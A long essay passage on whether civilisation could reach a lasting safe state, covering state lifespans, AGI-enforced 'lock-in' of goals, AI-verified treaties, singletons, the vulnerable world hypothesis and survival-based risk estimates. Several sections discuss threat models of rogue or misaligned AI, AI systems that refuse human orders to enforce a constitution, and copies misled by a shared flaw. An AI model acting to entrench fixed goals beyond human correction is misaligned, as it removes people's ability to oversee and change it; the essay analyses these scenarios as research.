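Shulman's criticism, quoted in the discussion of leopold's post, is more damaging. He wrote that treating policy as the whole world's collective decision amounts to "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that decided collectively would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals, and it would have used the warning from SARS to stop COVID-19 at the start. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and that fear need not fade as they grow richer. A wealthier world could afford a larger arms race. In the later model, x would then depend on what rivals were doing, and the mathematics would not make it fall.

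Shulman and Thorstad disagree about almost everything else here, but both doubt this route to safety. In the models, risk can fall towards zero even if technology keeps getting more dangerous and nobody cares about the distant future, provided that γ is above 1, safety remains affordable, and someone buys it for the world as a whole. The first condition has decent evidence, the second has not been measured well, and the third is false today. Shulman thinks very low risk and high consumption would both be within reach if countries could overcome their conflicts and their reluctance to pay for one another's safety. His optimism therefore depends much more on whether they can do that than on how rich they become.

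## Whether institutions and AI could keep a safe state in place

Countries that overcame their conflicts once would have to keep overcoming them. A safe state that lasted a million years would need a rule or institution that could outlast every kind of government people have tried so far. Shulman hopes that AI systems could enforce a fixed set of policies for billions of years, though no country has yet kept to one for even 10,000 years.

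### How long states have lasted

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested whether states become more fragile as they age. They studied 324 premodern states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a second database of 291 societies gave similar results, and the average lifespan was about 200 years.

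According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. A state's risk of collapse also rises with age but then levels off, so a few states have lasted for millennia. The risk stays high, though, and for the past two thousand years Chinese dynasties have lasted at most around 300 years.

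Differences in strength between states can't explain why risk rises with age, because they would make the average risk fall, as in Ord's account of the Lindy effect. So states seem to weaken as they age, perhaps because of growing inequality, environmental damage or conflict within the elite.

The data might exaggerate the effect, however. Kemp (2024) describes building the main database in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. He counted a polity as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on its ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify, and leaving out such cases would make young states look safer than they were. Kemp also reports an earlier study of 42 empires in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

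Many of the recorded endings were also much milder than a collapse. Kemp counts changes of dynasty and Rome's change from republic to empire as endings. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

Even so, this record falls far short of what a lasting safe state would need. If the risk of ending is constant, an average life of 200 years implies a risk of about 39% per century. A safe state with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century, more than 5,000 times lower.

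But civilisation has outlived every state that has ended, and a policy can outlive the state that adopted it. Suppose that regimes change every 200 years on average, and that each new regime has a 99% chance of keeping the old one's safeguards. The safeguards would last 20,000 years on average. For them to last a million years on average, no more than one new regime in 5,000 could drop them. Civilisation could survive a lapse, as the relapse model allows, but each lapse would expose it to the old dangers again.

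Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves. A lasting safe state might therefore need to keep a few rules fixed while allowing almost everything else to change.

### Whether humanity might grow wiser

Sagan thought the danger came from people gaining power faster than wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single, very young agent. He hopes it will acquire civilisational virtues, including prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities its members lack, so humanity as a whole might become more patient even if the average person did not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote more cautiously that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

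*High risk, low reward* objects that Sagan and Ord say little about why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would reduce risk quickly. Thorstad takes global unity as an example. Many nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would care about at most twenty times as many people as each of those nations does. Its concern for existential risk would therefore be at most twenty times greater. Even if that cut a risk of 20% per century twentyfold, to 1%, civilisation could expect to last only another 99 centuries. Reducing the risk to Shulman's one in a million would take a 200,000-fold cut.

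This is a good estimate of how much more a united world would care, but unity would also change the dangers. A world without rival states would have no foreign enemy to deter with nuclear weapons, although civil war would remain possible. The factor of twenty therefore doesn't limit how far unity could reduce risk.

Thorstad's argument about patience is stronger. Some countries have created commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and he accepts that such reforms have drawn more attention to climate change. But he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. For a lasting safe state, such a government would also have to keep winning elections, or at least make its policy so popular that its opponents would continue it.

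### How AI could hold a policy steady

In their 2022 paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman propose a different way of making a policy last, using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

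MacAskill retells their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He thinks the past may be a poor guide because AI might remove three old limits on rulers' control. Rulers die, they can't determine what the next generation will value, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone.

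Storing the goals is the simplest part of the scheme. They could be written in a constitution or held in the weights of an AI system, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Either can be stored as a digital file with extra digits that let a machine detect and repair damage, so small errors don't build up as they do when scribes copy a manuscript. Computers already do this very well, although somebody has to keep them running. But accurate copying also preserves mistakes, so people would have to get the goals right at the start.

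A stored text also needs someone to interpret it. Judges still disagree about what the US Constitution requires, more than two centuries after it was written. In MacAskill's version, engineers would build an AGI that understood a constitution and aimed to enforce it. The AI systems doing the daily work would learn and change, and the original AGI could be reloaded at any time to check that they still followed the constitution. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

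Such checks could make a large difference. Suppose engineers replace the working systems every ten years, and each replacement carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious change in goals. Without checks, the goals last 10,000 years on average. If the original catches 99.9% of the changes, they last 10 million years on average, and the risk of losing them is 1 in 100,000 per century. If every loss ends in catastrophe, that is still ten times Shulman's residual risk.

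This works only if the original is aligned, meaning it has the goal its makers intended. It must also understand a world that may have changed drastically, and teaching it about that world might alter it. Using a fresh copy for each decision would stop these alterations from accumulating. But all the copies would share the same weaknesses, so if a newer system found an argument that misled one copy, it could use that argument on every other copy.

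Enforcement requires power as well as understanding. MacAskill imagines that every military and police AI would obey the constitution and watch for attempts to build disloyal AIs. His example starts from a dominant power, which might be a country, company, alliance or world government. A single country could set up the same system within its borders, but the system would last only as long as the country could defend itself.

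To protect the AGI against disasters, its keepers would store copies in many places. Suppose there are five sites, each with an independent 1% chance per year of losing its copy. If the keepers replace lost copies every year, the chance of losing all five over a century is about 1 in 100 million. If they check only once a century, the chance is about 10%. As with settlements in space, the protection lasts only if someone replaces what is lost, and it doesn't cover a flaw that every copy shares.

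In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his blog series' argument that this could be the most important century in history. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but it mostly covers what would be technically possible. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that people will build such an institution, or that they will build one that keeps civilisation safe.

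### How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

A million-year institution could be built in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how the chance of failure changes from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 17% chance of completing the 17 stages that take it past a million years, and is certain to fail eventually. If the chance of failure halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never failing. The leaders would have to become more secure with every stage, because gaining more time is not enough.

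AGB doubted that people would keep trying to stay safe for so long. One reason they might, according to MacAskill, is that people in power usually want to keep it. He cites the many rulers who have wiped out rival beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people. He also thinks advanced technology could let people live indefinitely. Rulers who expected to be alive in a million years would have a selfish reason to prevent catastrophes in the distant future, so the impatience of ordinary voters would matter much less. This makes a lasting state more likely, but gives no reason to expect its rulers to be good.

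### Treaties between rivals

Rival powers might keep the peace without a world government. Shulman suggests that states could agree to give up war with weapons of mass destruction, and that AI systems they had built or inspected together would enforce the agreement.

This would address the arms races that he criticised the economic models for leaving out. Under an ordinary treaty, each side may fear that the other is cheating in secret, or that its next government will withdraw. Neither fear would have much basis if both countries' armed forces consisted of AI systems that would refuse an order to break the treaty. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties because they would avoid the losses from war and economic conflict.

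Each side would have to verify that every military and police AI in both countries was aligned with the treaty. Inspectors would need to work out an AI system's goals from its weights and be sure that nobody had hidden another army. A flaw that both sides' inspectors missed would affect both armies.

Present AI systems are far from meeting these requirements. MacAskill relies on future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and says only that these would make verification possible in principle. No general-purpose AI system has been in service for even a decade, so nobody has seen whether one could withstand centuries of political change and determined attack.

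Getting to the treaty might also be dangerous. A country that expects to win the race to build advanced AI has less reason to sign, and one that expects to lose has a reason to attack before it falls too far behind. MacAskill himself expects rapid AI progress to leave one country or alliance much stronger than the rest, because even a small lead would grow quickly. If he is right, the winner is more likely to rule the others or set the treaty's terms than to agree to a treaty as an equal.

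### Whether aligned AI could stop a rogue one

The forum participant who suspected a lasting risk of 1 to 5% per century from misaligned AI asked why anyone should expect aligned AI to defeat attacks more than 99.9% of the time. Shulman replied that the present is unusually dangerous because so many resources are unused. He thinks the solar system could support trillions of AGIs for every person alive today, so a rogue AI that appeared now would have enormous room to grow. If aligned AI were already using those resources, a new rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. AI police would also be well placed to stop anyone from building it.

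The reply is persuasive about an AI that starts small and needs to grow before it can do much harm, but less so about weapons that work at once. A rogue AI with a deadly pathogen would not need to outnumber the police, so stopping it would depend on physical defences such as Shulman's masks, filters and sterilisation. A large police force also would not help if it were itself misaligned, and a trillion copies of one system might all share a fault that had never mattered before.

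The reliability required also depends on how often someone tries. If there is one serious attempt per century, a defence that works 99.9% of the time leaves a risk of 0.1% per century, and civilisation can expect to last about 1,000 more centuries. With one attempt per year, the risk rises to 9.5% per century and the expected duration falls to fewer than ten centuries. To reach Shulman's one in a million per century with yearly attempts, the defence could fail no more than once in 100 million attempts. Much of the effort would therefore have to go into preventing attempts, which is why Shulman wants aligned AI to control the resources that a rogue would need.

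### A single decision-maker, and the vulnerable world

Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel uses the idea to define lock-in. Under this definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they don't change over time.

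In a world of several powers, conflict is a greater danger than a mistake that no one can correct. A singleton would have no rivals on Earth, so it could not lose a war or an arms race to one, and it could enforce a safety rule everywhere. But every region would then depend on the same decisions, and if the singleton made a fatal mistake, no independent power would be left to correct it.

Bostrom also argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that civilisation might need this kind of control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixture of good and bad. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physics had allowed people to make nuclear explosives at home from common materials, a few angry or reckless people could have destroyed city after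 city.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and they can't reliably solve serious problems of cooperation with each other. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation if they could. He thinks that making a vulnerable world safe would probably require both strong global governance and policing effective enough to stop people before they acted.

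If the hypothesis is true, some of Shulman's seven reasons matter more than others. Food stores and settlements would still be useful, but civilisation would be unlikely to become safe without control over dangerous inventions. The essay's argument that dangerous capabilities keep getting easier to obtain would then also be an argument for global policing. If the hypothesis is false, much looser arrangements might be enough. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and civilisation's survival so far is only weak evidence about the dangers of future inventions.

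### Thorstad's omission, and outside shocks

*High risk, low reward* mentions in a footnote the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage the risks. Thorstad sets it aside because it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. That is reasonable, but it leaves a serious gap in the case against a safe state, because Shulman's argument for a lasting policy is mainly about machines, while Thorstad's objections to wisdom and unity are about what people and human governments will do.

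Thorstad addresses part of the gap in a separate paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he doubts that AI systems will improve themselves at an explosive rate. He argues that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks or a shortage of resources may hold up progress. If he is right, the means of keeping a safe state in place may take much longer to arrive, and civilisation would be less likely to survive until then. Slow progress is therefore a strong objection to Shulman's timescale of "within a few centuries", but a weaker one to the claim that a lasting safe state is possible at all.

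New inventions could also destabilise a long-stable institution. A cheap new weapon might defeat its police systems, or a new kind of computer might make its safeguards useless. MacAskill argues that such surprises would become rarer as fewer possible inventions remained, and would stop at technological maturity. He also expects advanced AI to predict and manage almost any environmental danger. Civilisation would be most vulnerable in the years before that, when it was inventing things quickly and its institutions were still new.

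Alien civilisations are harder to plan for because no government on Earth can bring them into a treaty. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth disappeared. If that is roughly right, a civilisation that lasted long enough might well meet them. Shulman's one-in-a-million figure allows for such encounters.

### What a lasting state might preserve

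The same methods could keep a tyranny in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could copy his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. If no outsider had interfered, the regime could have lasted indefinitely. A future dictator might not need to watch the population. If most new minds were artificial and the regime could choose their preferences, it could create citizens who sincerely supported it. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the results might be much worse than stagnation.

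A safe state could enforce only one narrow rule, such as a ban on weapons able to destroy civilisation, and leave people free to change their politics, religion and way of life. Enforcing that rule would still require inspectors with access to every laboratory and data centre where someone might break it, and whoever controlled the inspectors would have a great deal of power. MacAskill also warns that even if a world committed itself only to some minimal moral norms, these might lead to a much more extensive lock-in.

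A credence in a lasting state therefore has to be divided between good and bad versions. Suppose someone gives 50% to a lasting state with a residual risk of one in a million per century, with 35 percentage points for a decent society and 15 for a permanent tyranny. The expected length is about 500,000 centuries however the 50% is divided. With this split, about 350,000 of those centuries would be decent and 150,000 tyrannical.

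The value of that future depends heavily on the split. If a century of tyranny is worth nothing, the future is worth 350,000 decent centuries. If a century of tyranny is as bad as a decent century is good, the total falls to 200,000. If it is about 2.3 times as bad, the total is zero, and the long future is worth no more in expectation than immediate extinction. This person gives civilisation a 50% chance of lasting for a very long time, but their credence in existential catastrophe, defined broadly to include permanent tyranny, is 65%.

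An AI that killed everyone would complicate the division further. MacAskill thinks it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. That would count as survival only if the machines were worthy successors, with lives that could go well or badly.

A policy can also make the future worse while making civilisation last longer. Suppose a global surveillance system would raise the credence in a lasting state from 50% to 60%, with two of the ten added percentage points going to a decent society and eight to tyranny. Civilisation's expected length would rise from 500,000 centuries to 600,000. If a century of tyranny is as bad as a decent century is good, the expected value of the future would fall from 200,000 decent centuries to 140,000.

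## How to put a number on the chance

The arguments about technology, wealth and institutions give reasons to expect or doubt a lasting safe state, but they don't set a value for p, the credence in one. Most people who want a number start from how long humanity has survived.

### What past survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival to put an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. If the annual rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the natural rate is almost certainly lower. A less cautious test, which rejects any rate that gives survival less than a 10% chance, lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000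 per year, or about 0.1% per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it further to 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. The method doesn't rely on a list of hazards, so the limits also cover natural dangers that nobody has identified.

Only survivors can look back at their own record, however. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, any species that studies its past will find a long record of survival, even if most such species die young. To correct for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that some further step, such as language or writing, had to happen before humans could study their own history. If this step has the same chance of happening in every year, the correction less than doubles the limits, however unlikely the step is, because a species in great danger would have to take the step early or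 not at all. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and the step normally takes a million years. The few species that reach science will typically do so after about 1,000 years, so their records will be short, unlike ours.

The correction becomes large only if early science is almost impossible. If science always took 200,000 years, we could learn nothing about the extinction rate from having survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also fit evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

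These limits don't apply to new technology, because they hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the looser test applied to that period rules out only risks above about 94% per century. If the risk were 20% per century, civilisation would have had an 83% chance of surviving those 81 years, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

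The paper uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how much larger the new dangers might be. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of the limits on natural risk.

Even for natural hazards, the strictest of these limits is more than 100 times Shulman's one in a million per century.

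### Choosing a reference class

A simple rule turns past survival into a forecast. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

T / (T + t).

The rule assumes we are seeing the thing at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life already gone is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least another t years if that fraction is no more than T/(T + t). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied this reasoning to Stonehenge, the Berlin Wall and humanity in 1993. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on research into societal collapse, reports his result for our species, a 95% chance of lasting at least 5,100 more years but no more than 7.8 million.

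To use the rule, we have to decide what is surviving. The table lists several reference classes, or kinds of thing whose record might help predict civilisation's future.

| What has survived | Age | Chance of another 10,000 years | Another million years | Another billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation with nuclear weapons | 81 years | 0.8% | 0.008% | 0.000008% |
| Civilisation | 10,000 years | 50% | 1% | 0.001% |
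| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 97% | 23% | 0.03% |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 99.5% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Complex life | 600 million years | 99.998% | 99.8% | 38% |
| Life | about 4 billion years | 99.9998% | 99.98% | 80% |

The estimated chance of lasting a billion years depends almost entirely on the reference class. AGB got 0.001% by using the age of civilisation. Christiano replied that this choice was "doing a huge amount of work" and that anyone unsure of the right class should use a mixture. If we give complex life only 1% of the weight and civilisation the other 99%, the chance rises to about 0.4%, nearly 400 times AGB's figure. The estimate stays near 0.001% only if we are almost certain that the older classes are irrelevant.

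The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, also replying to AGB, gave a reason to use them. He sees civilisation as the latest in a series of information-processing systems, after life, multicellular life and sexual selection. Species have died out, but each of these larger systems has persisted. The researcher Max Daniel worried that we might know only about the successes. If a new form of reproduction had appeared two billion years ago and vanished after 1,000 years, we might never have found out. He guessed that biologists know enough about evolution to rule out many such failures, but he wasn't sure.

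I think a bigger problem is that complex life consists of millions of separate lineages, and the others survive when one dies out. Human civilisation is so far a single connected system on one planet. The record of complex life is therefore better evidence about a civilisation of many independent settlements than about ours. Daniel also noted that a system could persist without being anything we care about.

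The rule is also based only on age. It implies that risk falls over time, but AGB thought that known dangers had been rising, and so considered even a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000 years "very generous". Christiano answered that change is unusually fast at present, and that this can't last because economic growth can't continue at this rate for much longer. He thinks change will more likely than not return to a slower pace. If he is right, the dangers of the last century are a poor guide to most of the next billion years.

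### Counting people instead of years

The doomsday argument applies similar reasoning to the order in which people are born. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If our place in the full sequence is random, there is an even chance that at most another 100 billion will follow. At the present 140 million births a year, that would take about 700 years. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which defends the argument, gives this figure as its median. The same reasoning gives civilisation less than one chance in a million of lasting another billion years at that birth rate.

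The main reply is that a larger total population would also have given each of us more chances to exist. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two start out equally likely. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 200 billion if the total is the smaller one. But the larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so if that makes our existence 1,000 times as likely, the two effects cancel and the totals remain equally likely given our birth order. Critics object that this reply favours enormous populations without direct evidence for them.

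Christiano rejects the doomsday argument's assumption that we should reason as if we could equally well have been anyone. The argument supports extreme pessimism only for people who are extremely confident in its assumptions. Someone who gives those assumptions 30% credence should cut their credence in a very long future by at most 30%.

### Whether a billion years means a million separate tests

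AGB objected to the common argument that it is overconfident to be more than 99% sure that humanity will last less than a billion years. AGB suspected that 99% seems extreme only because we are used to percentages. In finance, where people often count in hundredths of a percent, it might not. We can also be extremely confident that a long series of events won't all happen. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row is about one in a billion, and to survive a billion years humanity has to get through a million millennia.

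Christiano replied that extinction next year also requires a long series of events, because Alice has to die, then Bob, and so on through billions of people. But one cause could kill them all, so the length of the series doesn't make extinction nearly impossible. One cause could likewise make every later millennium safe. A long list of events justifies extreme confidence only if we have reason to think the events are mostly independent.

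Forecasters have made this mistake. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the forecaster Nate Silver in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. But a candidate who does better than expected at one stage will probably do so at the next. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post gave a similar example from basketball. A model that treated each game as independent gave three of the 30 NBA teams less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each of winning as many games as they did. Those teams were probably better than the model assumed.

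The same problem arises when we multiply chances of survival across threats instead of dates. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) supposes that civilisations face N independent threats, and that the fraction surviving each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average chance of surviving them all is then 1 in 2^N, or 50% for one threat and 3% for five, even before any doomsday reasoning. But a civilisation that controls engineered pathogens well might also be good at controlling other weapons, and the 3% would then be too low.

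Daniel added that we might have the wrong model altogether. If someone takes a coin from their pocket and flips it 30 times, the chance of getting all heads depends mostly on whether the coin is fair. If one coin in 10,000 has two heads, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, whereas it would be about one in a billion if we knew the coin was fair.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had made the general point about scientific estimates of risk. Let X be an event, and let A mean that the argument used to estimate its probability is sound. Then

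P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even one chance in 1,000 of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

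At a constant risk of 1% per century, civilisation's chance of surviving a billion years has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the constant-risk model is wrong, and that civilisation would then have a 10% chance of lasting that long. The formula then gives an overall chance of 0.5%, essentially all of which comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

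Optimists should have the same doubts about their own calculations. Suppose someone calculates a residual risk of one in a million per century, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the safeguards don't work and the real risk is 1% per century. The risk in the next century is then about 11 in a million. But the expected length falls by only about 0.1%, for the same reason that doubt about whether a simulation shutdown is possible reduces it so little.

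AGB answered that anyone who takes a billion-year future seriously has to be extremely confident about survival in some later millennia. If the chance of surviving a millennium never rises above 99.99%, the chance of surviving a million of them is less than 1 in 10^43. Daniel agreed. AGB also accepted that this confidence could be reasonable, since a humanity that had already survived 500,000 millennia would have overwhelming evidence that its world was safe. Under the age rule, its chance of surviving the next millennium would be 99.9998%.

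That resolves much of the dispute. We don't need to be extremely confident today that the far future is safe, so the number of millennia is no reason to put the chance near zero. But we can't work out the chance just by avoiding overconfidence.

Modesty can also lead to bad estimates. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Daniel suggested asking how much of our understanding of the world would have to be wrong for an event to happen. A particle collider could destroy the Earth only if our understanding of basic physics were badly wrong, while a very long future seems compatible with physics and with plausible theories of culture and economics. That is a good reason not to treat a long future as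 nearly impossible, though many futures compatible with those theories are still very unlikely.

### Four histories of risk

Another participant in the discussion under Thorstad's post tried to get a starting estimate by comparing four possible histories:

- Risk has always been low, and the evidence that it is high now is mistaken.
- Risk has always been high and will stay high.
- Risk used to be low, is high now and will stay high.
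- Risk used to be low, is high now and will become low again.

Thorstad's argument starts from a high present risk, which rules out the first history. Past survival rules out the second, because at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than 1 in 10^190. The remaining possibilities are that risk stays high or that it falls again. The participant saw no strong reason to think it more likely to stay high, and thought it would take good arguments to push the credence in a fall below 10%, let alone below 1 in 100,000.

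A critic replied that the last history includes many futures that would not help much, because risk might take thousands of years to fall or might not fall far. Other patterns also make continued danger more likely. If risk rises and falls in very long cycles, we could be near the start of a long dangerous phase. If large changes are rare, the present level will probably persist. The critic also thought it a mistake to discuss risks from technology without considering technology in detail.

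The participant conceded that overlooking cycles was "a pretty large mistake", but still doubted that such general reasoning could justify more than one to three nines of confidence (90% to 99.9%) that risk won't fall. That would leave a credence of 0.1% to 10% that it will.

The participant also compared civilisation's risk with a person's risk of dying. After an illness or a shooting, a survivor's risk often returns to about its old level but rarely falls to a small fraction of it. This suggests that a safe state with far less risk than our ancestors faced is less likely. But a return to the old level would be enough for a long future. If the risk per century fell from 20% to 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for natural hazards, and stayed there, civilisation could expect to last about another million years.

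### What forecasters expect by 2100

Forecasts of extinction depend heavily on judgement because even good data only cover disasters much smaller than extinction. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern was seen across only three powers of ten in death toll and has to be extended through another seven, where a very slight deviation from it would change the answer a thousandfold.

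The best-known attempt to collect careful judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. The participants were experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts.

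According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Forecasts of extinction should therefore be lower than forecasts of existential catastrophe.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave respondents examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. At least one of these medians is badly wrong, and neither is much use as a measure of extinction risk. The experiment didn't test whether specialists or superforecasters would be equally sensitive to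 the wording.

All these forecasts stop at 2100, so they don't show whether we are in a time of perils or in permanent danger. If the risks stayed constant, the superforecasters' 1% would be about 1.3% per century and the experts' 6% about 7.6%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats a dramatic transformation of the economy, most likely through AI, as one way its time of perils could end. In the tournament forecasts it uses, the median superforecaster gave such a transformation a 2.75% chance, and the median AI specialist 25%. The specialists fear AI more than the superforecasters do, but they also think it much more likely to change the world enough to make Shulman's safeguards possible.

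### A thousand years ahead

In a 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He compared three kinds of model. The first is a time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves at random between conditions, and several possible causes of collapse compete. In the third, risk depends on how technological capability and governance develop together. He set the natural risk using the limit from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and adjusted the other rates to fit the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

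The median chance of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49%, equivalent to constant risks of about 0.1% and 6.5% per century. Almost all of this spread came from the choice of model, which mattered more than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term risk is best read as "a statement about the modeller's structural prior" rather than a measurement.

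The range partly reflects different circumstances, since the 1% is for a "post-alignment" case and the 49% isn't. The tournament forecasts were also about extinction, while the models estimate collapse, and the data could not show how the two are related. But we should expect the main result, because we can't use forecasts that stop at 2100 to determine which model is right about later centuries.

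*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates collapse and recovery, and its results similarly depend on its assumptions. In most of its collapse-prone futures, civilisation runs down its resources, so the rate of depletion matters a great deal. In another, outside hazards are the main cause of collapse, and the assumed hazard rate matters most. We can use the simulation to compare these futures, but we still have to decide how likely each one is.

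### What people say they believe

Few people have published a credence in a safe state, and most of the numbers in the next table are estimates of slightly different things. Christiano, Cotton-Barratt and Daniel gave theirs in reply to AGB.

| Person or source | Date | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | September 2022 | Reaching a safe state | "more than 50% likely to get to that kind of robust state" |
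| Ord, according to Shulman | September 2022 | The same | "I believe Toby does as well" |
| Christiano | January 2021 | Lasting a billion years | "~1/2 probability", even if confined to Earth |
| Daniel | January 2021 | His credence in civilisation lasting a billion years | 90% confident that over ten years it "won't fall below 0.1%" |
| Cotton-Barratt | January 2021 | Civilisation continuing indefinitely | "we might be quite optimistic" |
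| AGB | January 2021 | Surviving to the year 3000 | "<10%", before encountering effective altruism |
| *Extinction risk and longtermism* | 2024 | Something ensuring long-term survival | "five or ten percent" |

Christiano said he could imagine someone arguing him down to 1/4 or even 1/8, but that each further halving would be much harder. Daniel would be sceptical of anyone sure their credence would never fall below 40%. AGB called the "<10%" figure a gut response. That figure implies an average risk of at least 21% per century, close to the 20% that Thorstad uses.

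Shulman's and AGB's views are closer than they look. A 50% credence in a safe state, with a residual risk of one in a million per century, gives about a 0.002% chance of lasting a billion years, and AGB's rule of thumb gives 0.001%. Christiano's 50% is more than 20,000 times higher than either, so he must expect a much lower residual risk than Shulman's.

### A worked estimate

We can combine these pieces into an estimate of p. It won't be precise, but it makes clear which judgements matter most.

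**Reference classes** give a rough check on the final answer. The estimated chance of surviving another million years is 1% based on the age of civilisation and 23% based on the age of *Homo sapiens*. The older classes are less relevant while humanity depends on one planet.

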